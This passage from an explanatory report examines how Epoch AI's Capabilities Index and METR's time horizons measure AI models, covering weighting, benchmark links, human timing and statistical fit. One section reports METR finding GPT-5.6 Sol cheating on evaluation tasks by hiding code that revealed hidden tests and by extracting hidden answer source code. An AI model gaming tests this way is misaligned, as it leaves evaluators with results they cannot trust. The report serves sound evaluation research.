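| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.7 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 141.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

None of them moved by more than 2.3 points, but some neighbours changed places. GPT-4.5 is now ahead of o1-mini, and Claude Opus 4 is ahead of o1. These differences reflect the new method as well as new scores, new benchmarks and changes in which settings count, so it is impossible to tell how much the method alone contributed. It seems that the rough ordering survived these changes together but gaps of a point or two did not. Some movement is unavoidable because Epoch refits everything together, so a new benchmark can shift an AI model's value even if the model's own scores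 haven't changed.

### How much weight a score carries

The index has no fixed weights. According to Epoch AI, the benchmarks with the most signal count for more. For a score near 50%, the standard error of an ability estimate based on that score alone is roughly the benchmark's noise divided by a quarter of its slope. If the noise is 0.1, the standard error is about 2 points for one ARC-AGI score and about 5 for one WeirdML score. Since a score's weight is proportional to the inverse square of its standard error, the ARC-AGI score counts nearly seven times as much.

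Suppose an AI model scores 60% on ARC-AGI and 30% on WeirdML. The first score alone implies an ECI of 147, and the second implies 135. The fit gives about 146, rather than the midpoint of 141, because it gives more weight to ARC-AGI, whose curve is steeper. An ECI of 146 predicts about 52% on each benchmark. The fit treats the differences between these predictions and the actual scores as noise, so the ECI doesn't show the AI model's particular strengths and weaknesses.

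Giving more weight to benchmarks with steeper slopes is a reasonable way to estimate one underlying ability, if there is one, but less clearly a reasonable way to decide what matters. A benchmark can have a steep slope because its problems are all of one narrow kind and nearly equal in difficulty, while a broad collection of professional work will tend to have a shallow slope and count for less.

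Epoch says that AI models get a higher ECI by performing better on harder benchmarks, but the index doesn't award extra points just because a benchmark is hard. A benchmark, like a single task, is informative mainly about models whose ability is near its difficulty.

Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that, because each benchmark counts as a single unit, splitting one into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight, although the questions are the same. In the current list, FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 are separate benchmarks, as are OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. The fit treats their errors as independent, so an AI model that is unusually good at advanced mathematics gets credit for it twice, and its interval will be too narrow.

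### How firmly shared AI models join the benchmarks

Very few AI models have scores on both the oldest and the newest benchmarks, so the fit relies on chains of models. A model from 2023 might have scores on HellaSwag and MMLU, two older question sets. A later one might have scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a current one on GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Comparing the first model with the last then depends on every link between them.

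Epoch AI describes its evaluations as sparse. To compare benchmarks in pairs, it used 17 that each shared at least five AI models with every other. Those 17 are less than a third of the benchmarks now in the index. In the original data, Ho and colleagues found that 20 of their 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five AI models with METR's set of time horizons.

The published intervals reflect the length of the chains. In the September 2026 table, the interval is about 3 points wide for o3, which lies between the two anchors, where there are plenty of scores. It is 9 points wide for GPT-4 and 18 for LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in early 2023. StableLM-tuned-alpha-7B, a weak early model, has an ECI of 54 with an interval from 33 to 72. The leading models of summer 2026 have intervals 6 points wide.

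Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for its own use and added its private benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a short third-party profile. Anthropic's version covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, even though it uses the same formula and much of the same data, because too few shared models connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

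### Agent suites among the inputs

In September 2026 the index drew on 59 benchmarks and gave values for 264 AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It had used 41 benchmarks in June and added seven in early July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Epoch groups the benchmarks by where the scores come from, and there is no official count of agent suites. About 17 of the 59 clearly qualify, if the term covers suites in which an AI model acts over many steps in some environment:

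- **software and computer use:** SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE, GSO, Terminal-Bench 2.0, OSWorld, OSWorld 2.0 and MirrorCode, in which AI models rebuild real programs from scratch, sometimes working for weeks
- **security and AI research:** Cybench, ExploitBench and PostTrainBench
- **office and freelance work:** APEX-Agents, The Agent Company, Remote Labor Index and DeepResearchBench
- **games:** BALROG and EBR-bench, in which AI models play a complex board game repeatedly to see if they learn from experience
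- **mixed, mostly software:** METR Time Horizons

A few others, such as FrontierCode and GDPval, are borderline, so a strict count might give 15 and a loose one 20. Either way, most of the inputs test other things, such as mathematics, science, puzzles, general knowledge, creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken.

The agent suites' share of the weight varies by AI model. It is probably close to zero for many small AI models from 2023, because most of the benchmarks developers reported then were sets of short questions. For a current AI model it should be well above 17 in 59, because the old question sets are saturated and hardly affect its estimate. But the share is still too small to make the ECI a measure of agent ability. An AI model that answers difficult questions very well but fails at long desktop tasks could still have a high ECI. Epoch also publishes separate indices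 for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity.

METR's results were not among the original 38 benchmarks, but the list now includes METR Time Horizons. Every input has to be a score between 0 and 1, and Epoch does not explain in the list how it converts time horizons from minutes. When Ho and colleagues compared their ability estimates with METR's time horizons, the two came from separate data. Today's ECI partly contains METR's numbers, so agreement between them is slightly less impressive. The effect is probably small because the fit includes 58 other benchmarks, except for an AI model that has only a handful of scores.

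### Where the scores come from

Epoch runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, it uses the scores developers report for their own models. Epoch acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick these scores, and hopes that its own runs and the independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as well as good ones, will limit the effect.

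Nearly all of the 14 are old question sets, and Cybench is the only agent suite. Selective reporting should therefore matter most for AI models at the bottom of the scale that have few other scores. It could make early AI models look stronger than they were, and the rise since then look smaller.

Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which inflates the score even if they hide no results. To test for this, Ho and colleagues estimated abilities separately from nine recent benchmarks that a leading developer had reported at least once and ten recent ones that none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about 3 points on the current scale. Random splits produced differences of that size fairly often, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37, so they found no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

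I don't think this shows that the index is free of problems. Nineteen benchmarks give a weak test, and 3 points is about the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The test also can't detect gaming confined to a few developers. Epoch thinks there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open-weight and proprietary models.

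Scores also vary with the scaffold. Ho and colleagues left out the many SWE-bench Verified entries that pair a model with a specially tuned scaffold, because these agents rarely appear on other benchmarks and would have made the models look stronger than they typically are. The fit can only treat the remaining differences between the leaderboards' set-ups as noise.

Refusals show how large such differences can be. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Anthropic's safety filters blocked requests to Claude Fable 5, some evaluators counted the refusal as a failure and others let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a rival index, recorded such fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks. If Opus 4.8 solved all of those tasks, the two methods would give scores about 8 percentage points apart. Near the middle of a benchmark's score range, that gap corresponds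 to about 1.5 ECI points with ARC-AGI's slope and 4 with WeirdML's.

Epoch also takes each AI model's best score on each benchmark across its settings, such as different amounts of thinking effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. The result may not describe any single agent, since the terminal score can come from one setting and the mathematics score from another. Epoch has published values for individual settings too, including an ECI of 142.0 for GPT-5 mini at medium effort. The September table lists GPT-5 mini at 145.9, though other changes to the fit may explain part of the gap.

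Taking the best of several settings also rewards luck, just as publishing only the best of several scores does. This bias occurs on every benchmark where an AI model has several settings, so adding benchmarks won't average it away. It partly cancels when the AI models have about the same number of settings.

### New benchmarks that few AI models can do

Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few AI models did well on them, so most scores lay on the flat, lower part of the curve, where a score gives little information about difficulty.

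If the best AI model has an ECI of 160 and scores 3% on a new agent suite, the suite's difficulty would be about 177 with a slope of 0.21, or about 203 with a slope of 0.08. Both fit the 3% score exactly, but a future model with an ECI of 170 would score 20% in the first case and 6% in the second. Someone who used the higher difficulty to forecast when agents will manage this kind of work would expect it much too late if the lower one was right.

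If a suite's difficulty is overestimated, the first AI model to do well on it will get an inflated ECI, especially if it has few other scores. As more AI models get middling scores on the suite, refitting can correct both the difficulty and the ability. The rule that an AI model needs four scores between 10% and 90% gives some protection, because it keeps the model's ECI from depending entirely on the flat parts of curves. Epoch gives no matching rule for benchmarks. The long, open-ended suites that matter most for judging autonomy are often new and hard, so their difficulties are the least certain on the scale.

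Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can reach, which makes a benchmark look harder than it is, and Epoch corrects for this where it can. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, so Epoch rescales the scores to make 57% count as full marks. A raw score of 30% becomes about 53%. If a model has scores on both the old and the corrected version, Epoch uses only the corrected one. Epoch also rescales multiple-choice benchmarks so that random guessing gets zero. These corrections require knowing the error rate or the guessing rate, and few agent benchmarks have been audited for either.

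### Values in September 2026

The table gives some of Epoch's values from early September 2026, before OpenAI's GPT-6 models entered the index.

| AI model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
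| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The top four AI models are within 1.5 points of one another, and each has an interval about 6 points wide, so their order means little. Still, the gap between two models with scores on the same benchmarks is more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Part of the uncertainty about the leading models comes from the anchors and from the slopes of the hardest benchmarks, and errors there tend to move all the leaders' scores together.

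Some intervals are very lopsided, which the ranking alone does not show. Qwen3-Max has an ECI of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, which would place it anywhere from below Claude Opus 4 to above Kimi K3. Its estimate probably depends heavily on one or two scores.

### An index with fixed weights

Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index more simply. It runs a chosen set of evaluations on each AI model and averages the scores with weights fixed in advance. Artificial Analysis lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, two of them from the Terminal-Bench family.

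The simpler index has some advantages over the ECI. One organisation runs all the benchmarks, so conditions vary less, and no AI model's value depends on other models' results. When the company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) could give it a value of 20 without refitting anything. Readers can also dispute the index's weights more easily, because a person chose them, whereas the ECI's weights depend on slopes and noise that few readers will look up.

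The two approaches can give different results for the same scores. The AI model in the earlier example has 60% on ARC-AGI and 30% on WeirdML. A model with 45% on both has the same equal-weight average, but Epoch's formula puts the first model about 1.5 points ahead because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope.

An index with fixed weights requires a full set of results for every AI model, and changing its evaluations changes the scale. The Artificial Analysis index had ten evaluations when Claude Fable 5 came out and has nine now. Values from the two versions can't be compared unless someone reruns the older AI models, many of which developers eventually withdraw. Epoch can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one and keep the old AI models on its scale, provided that enough of them have scores on benchmarks from both before and after the change.

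## METR's time horizon, which measures difficulty in human working time

METR's time horizon describes the work an AI model can do by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An ECI of 155 lets you compare a model with others, but it doesn't describe any work that the model could do.

An agent with a time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent can work unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates.

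### How METR times people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gave them the same working environment as the agents. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for completing a task and for doing so faster than other people.

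A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would raise the human times by about 25%.

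The human time estimates count only successful attempts, and on the longer tasks 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish, so leaving out failures makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues left them out because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to agents. Some lacked the expertise, some got bored, and the payment scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on to an easier task. The time horizon they computed for the people themselves was about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them to spend up to eight hours on each task, and Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low.

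Human time also depends on who is doing the work. In a small experiment on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were roughly those predicted from the contractors' times, and much worse than those predicted from the maintainers' times. One issue required simple comments in ten files. Maintainers needed under five minutes, a contractor took an hour and a half, and agents failed in all 30 attempts. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

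### The formula

Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to that agent's results:

log[p / (1 − p)] = slope × (log horizon − log human time)

Here p is the chance of success. This is an item-response formula in which the agent's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon and the task's difficulty is the logarithm of its human time. Removing the logarithms gives a simpler form:

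odds of success = (horizon / human time)^slope

If the slope is 1, the agent's horizon corresponds to its strength in the Rasch model, and the human time corresponds to the task's resistance. An agent with a two-hour horizon has odds of success of four to one on a half-hour task and one to four on an eight-hour task.

METR sets task difficulties by timing people, so its fit estimates only two numbers for each agent, a horizon and a slope. METR can fit each agent separately, so adding a new agent never changes the others' values, whereas in Epoch's index it can. Timing people also gives a finite difficulty to a task that every agent fails, while an ordinary item-response fit needs a prior to do this. However, each slope belongs to an agent rather than a task, so the fit can't give more weight to tasks that are especially good at separating strong agents from weak ones.

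Solving the formula for human time gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at success rate p = 50% horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/slope)

For an 80% success rate, the multiplier is (1/4)^(1/slope). The table shows the results for two agents with the same 50% horizon of two hours.

| | Slope 1 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on a 7.5-minute task | 94% | 80% |
| Chance of success on a 30-minute task | 80% | 67% |
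| Chance of success on an 8-hour task | 20% | 33% |
| 80% horizon | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. As METR acknowledges, an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when it gets better at the tasks it solves 20% of the time. Horizons at higher success rates are harder to measure. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 very varied tasks at each length. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no agent could reach 99%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

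Some tasks are variants of one another, such as making crosswords of different sizes. METR groups these into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats the fit thousands of times on randomly resampled families, tasks and attempts. The resulting intervals are wide. In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note on limitations, had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more certain, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every agent's horizon.

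### Three suites joined by human time

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families. It combines three suites:

- **SWAA** (software atomic actions) has 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files.
- **HCAST** contributes 157 tasks, which range from looking up a fact, at about a minute, to writing fast graphics-card code for a trading program, at eight hours. The longest takes about 30 hours.
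- **RE-Bench** contributes five machine-learning research problems, which METR rates at eight hours each.

Merging these suites requires converting between scales, and METR does this using human time. RE-Bench originally gave a continuous score, such as a trained model's accuracy or its win rate against others. METR converts this to a pass or fail, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours. Passing a RE-Bench task then counts the same as passing any other eight-hour task in a family of the same size.

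Linking the suites by human working time assumes that the times are comparable, but METR timed people differently in each suite. Contractors did the HCAST tasks, and their times include reading the instructions. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a web application, and timing started after they had read the general instructions. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in agents' success rates between the SWAA tasks and the shortest HCAST tasks, which could come from the different timing methods or from real differences between the suites.

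METR has no usable measurement of human working time for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are most common among the longest tasks. When METR released version 1.1 in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. Estimates can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, for one HCAST task, METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard version.

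The change from the original 170 tasks to version 1.1 partly tests how well human working time measures difficulty. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. If human time measured difficulty perfectly, these changes would leave every horizon the same apart from noise.

| AI model | Original suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
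| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new values are generally within the old intervals, but they fell for older AI models and rose for newer ones, a pattern random noise would not usually produce. METR also changed the software that runs the agents, but its checks suggest this had a small effect. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

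### Testing whether human time predicts difficulty for AI

METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. Kwa and colleagues found strong support for this on their own tasks, where the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

Human working time doesn't explain all the variation in agents' success rates, and the rest is partly systematic. METR rated each HCAST and RE-Bench task on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment or a resource the agent can easily waste. Among HCAST tasks of the same length, the average success rate fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra sign. Measuring difficulty in human time therefore treats a messy task and a tidy one of the same length as equally difficult, although agents succeed less often on the messy one.

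Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, using its existing estimates of how long each issue takes to fix. This gives the same AI model two time horizons, both in minutes.

| AI model | METR's tasks (minutes) | SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 29 | 17 |
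| o1 | 39 | 51 |

The time horizons measured on SWE-bench Verified and on METR's own tasks differ by a factor of nearly eight for the weakest model and roughly agree for o1. Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the time estimates. The SWE-bench Verified labels estimate how long a task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors had not done so, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes. Human times from two suites are therefore comparable only if they are for the same kind of person working under the same conditions.

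On some kinds of task, human working time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different tasks, but lists simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as exceptions. METR points to another example, SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found that prices didn't correlate with an AI model's success rate. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. In domains outside software, the same AI model's time horizons can differ by orders of magnitude.

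### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Even where longer tasks are harder, difficulty may not increase with human time in the way METR assumes. In METR's formula, difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's public results for 26 AI models. They fitted four statistical models:

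- METR's standard fit, with a separate slope for each agent.
- The same fit with one slope for all agents, an option that METR had also tried.
- A fit with one slope in which a flexible curve replaces the straight line. All agents share the curve, which can rise quickly or slowly but can't fall.
- An item-response model that uses the same kind of curve but lets each task be harder or easier than its human time suggests. Tasks in one family can deviate together, and an agent's repeated attempts at one task can succeed or fail together.

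To compare them, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group's results from a fit to the other four. Keeping families whole prevented a fit from learning about a task from its near-copies. They used four scores, two for the predicted chances of success and two for the quality of the time horizons near 50% and 80%. With three ways of weighting the tasks, this made 12 comparisons.

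The fit with one shared slope beat METR's standard fit in 11 of the 12, and both curved fits beat the shared-slope fit in all 12. The improvement is clearest when all the AI models are pooled, and for most individual models it is too small to rule out chance. Much of it comes from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly released in the GPT-4 era. The fits are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the curve changes estimates of past progress more than estimates of current ability.

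The fitted curve converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range differ in difficulty, but human time is a poor predictor of which ones are hard.

If the curve were completely flat between 2 and 30 minutes, an agent that solved 48% of the tasks would have a horizon under 2 minutes, and one that solved 52% would have a horizon over 30 minutes. A tiny gain in ability would look like a more than fifteenfold gain in time. The real curve does rise a little, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

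The way METR timed people may be part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This increases a task's human time without making the task much harder for an agent.

Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model gives each AI model an ability as well as a time horizon. When they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's scale, the abilities matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), visibly better than the item-response model's time horizons did. This is because an agent's fitted ability depends on its results on all the tasks, so the flat stretch hardly affects it, and METR's straight line does not follow that stretch.

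As a result, equal multiples on METR's chart correspond to roughly equal gains in ability, as they should on a common scale. But in the flat stretch, the minutes don't match the length of task that an agent solves half the time. The corrected horizons have the right minutes, but equal multiples no longer mean equal gains.

Nguyen and Fithian assume, without testing, that the tasks represent real work, that one ability number is enough for each agent, and that METR measured human time well. They also warn that tasks longer than 30 hours could bring new flat or steep stretches that a straight-line fit would not detect.

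### What a 50% chance means for a single task

A time horizon of two hours could mean that an agent completes half of all two-hour tasks every time and fails the rest every time, or that it has a 50% chance on each of them. METR found something in between for GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at the time to be 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

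If each task had been a coin toss, all eight attempts would have ended the same way on fewer than 1% of the tasks. The 50% figure therefore mostly describes a mixture of tasks that GPT-5 can do and tasks that it can't, and trying again would help on only about a third of the tasks. We can't tell the two groups apart by human working time, because all the tasks take people about equally long.

Across the 26 AI models, not just GPT-5, Nguyen and Fithian report that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same result. That share would be about 60% if attempts were independent and the shared-slope fit were right. As with GPT-6 Astra in CWE-bench, repeating a task adds little information, so METR can narrow its intervals mainly by adding more tasks.

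### How much the choices in the fit change the answer

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected all its estimates. Its software penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions. A strong agent's curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length, which makes its horizon too long. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons changed more.

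The same note shows that an agent's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the model's results to count every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, that horizon fell to 9 hours. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of success on very easy tasks, a few failures there are so unlikely that fitting them flattens the entire curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer human time. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

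Results on longer tasks can distort the estimate the other way. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of attempts at one- to two-hour tasks. But its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because failing every task between two and four hours lowered the curve. With so few tasks at each length, the 60% success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points.

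METR tried several other curves, including some that allow for occasional careless failures on easy tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable modeling choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. A single shared slope gave the best predictions for families left out of the fit, and Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed this with their own scores.

Errors in the human times also cause bias. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task can end up among the longest in the suite because someone overestimated it, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures suggest. This inflates the horizons of the strongest agents. Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

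To see how much errors in the human times matter, METR added extra random noise to those times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. The correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

| How METR computed the estimate | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
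| Standard fit, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all agents | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard fit, corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard fit, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The row for private tasks leaves out the roughly 15% of the suite that METR has made public. Four public RE-Bench problems account for most of the difference from the full-suite result. Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts at each of them, and Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Its strength on one kind of problem therefore added almost five hours to an estimate meant to summarise software work in general.

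Most of these alternatives give shorter horizons for recent AI models, but generally within METR's published intervals. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### Above 16 hours

The 1.1 suite has only 31 tasks of at least eight hours and none longer than 30 hours. Once an agent succeeds at most of the long tasks, there is no data on where its success curve drops below 50%, so the horizon depends on extending that curve past the suite's longest tasks.

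As a simplified example of how unstable this becomes, suppose an agent solves 80% of one-hour tasks and the formula exactly fits its success rates at one hour and 16 hours.

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Slope | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 16 hours |
| 60% | 0.35 | 50 hours |
| 70% | 0.19 | 1,250 hours |

A rise from 50% to 60% triples the horizon, and a further rise to 70% multiplies it by 25. If the suite had ten tasks of this length, each of those increases would depend on one task.

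When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

The next month, METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into a further problem. The agent often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public AI model it had tested with the same scaffold. It reports three results:

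| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is over five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody can know from an attempt in which it cheated. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions and the scaffold's prompts affect how often agents cheat, so the rate may not be a fixed property of the AI model.

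METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used the long-term trend, along with other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading AI models in software and research work. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

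## Extending the time unit to other kinds of task

METR's formula isn't specific to software, so in principle it can convert scores on any benchmark into minutes, as long as each task has a human completion time. METR tried this on other people's benchmarks in 2025, and other groups have since estimated time horizons for cybersecurity and office work.

### METR's study of nine existing benchmarks

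In *How does time horizon vary across domains?*, Kwa and Cheng (2025) applied METR's method to nine existing benchmarks. They relied mainly on available evidence of how long the tasks take people, which varied in quality. People who tried the original OSWorld tasks had taken a median of about 112 seconds. For contest mathematics, an early version of the analysis divided people's average time on a question by the share who answered it correctly, so a question that takes 10 minutes and that half of them get right counts as 20 minutes. As a proxy for human time, they used the length of the video for video benchmarks and the price of the job for SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs.

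Some benchmarks are multiple-choice, so an AI model can earn marks by guessing. METR therefore added a term for chance:

expected score = chance + (1 − chance) × 1 / [1 + (human time / horizon)^slope]

Chance is the score from guessing, which is 25% on four-option questions and zero on most agent tasks. If a four-option question takes humans as long as an AI model's horizon, the model's expected score is 62.5%, because it answers half of such questions correctly without guessing, and guessing gets a quarter of the rest.

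How METR fits the horizon depends on how much detail a benchmark publishes. When every task has a human time and a result, METR fits the horizon as it does on its own suite. When scores are available only for subsets of tasks, METR fits the curve to the subsets. When a benchmark publishes only an overall score, that one number can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR borrows a slope of 0.6 from its own suite and solves for the horizon. Each doubling of human time then lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.87 in the formula above.

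Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 10 minutes, guessing earns nothing, and an agent scores 75%. Its odds of success are three to one, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 1.83, so the agent's horizon is 1.83 doublings above 10 minutes, or about 36 minutes. The table gives horizons for other slopes and scores.

| Score on 10-minute tasks | Slope 1.2 per doubling | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.3 |
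|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 11 minutes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 75% | 19 minutes | 36 minutes | 127 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 127 minutes | 27 hours |

The slope has little effect on the horizon when the success rate is near 50%, but at 90%, halving the slope from 0.6 to 0.3 multiplies the horizon by almost 13.

A slope of 0.6 may not suit every kind of work. Liu and colleagues found that success falls much more steeply with estimated human time on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified than on MLE-bench or GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. If the true slope is flatter than 0.6, using 0.6 underestimates the horizons of strong agents and overestimates those of weak ones. Liu and colleagues also think that METR's approach relies on rules of thumb for each benchmark, which will become more fragile as benchmarks become more varied and open-ended.

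### Horizons in mid-2025, and the gap for computer use

METR's horizons for the leading AI models of mid-2025 clustered between about 50 and 200 minutes on software, mathematics and science questions. Horizons for computer use, where an agent works through a screen as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter.

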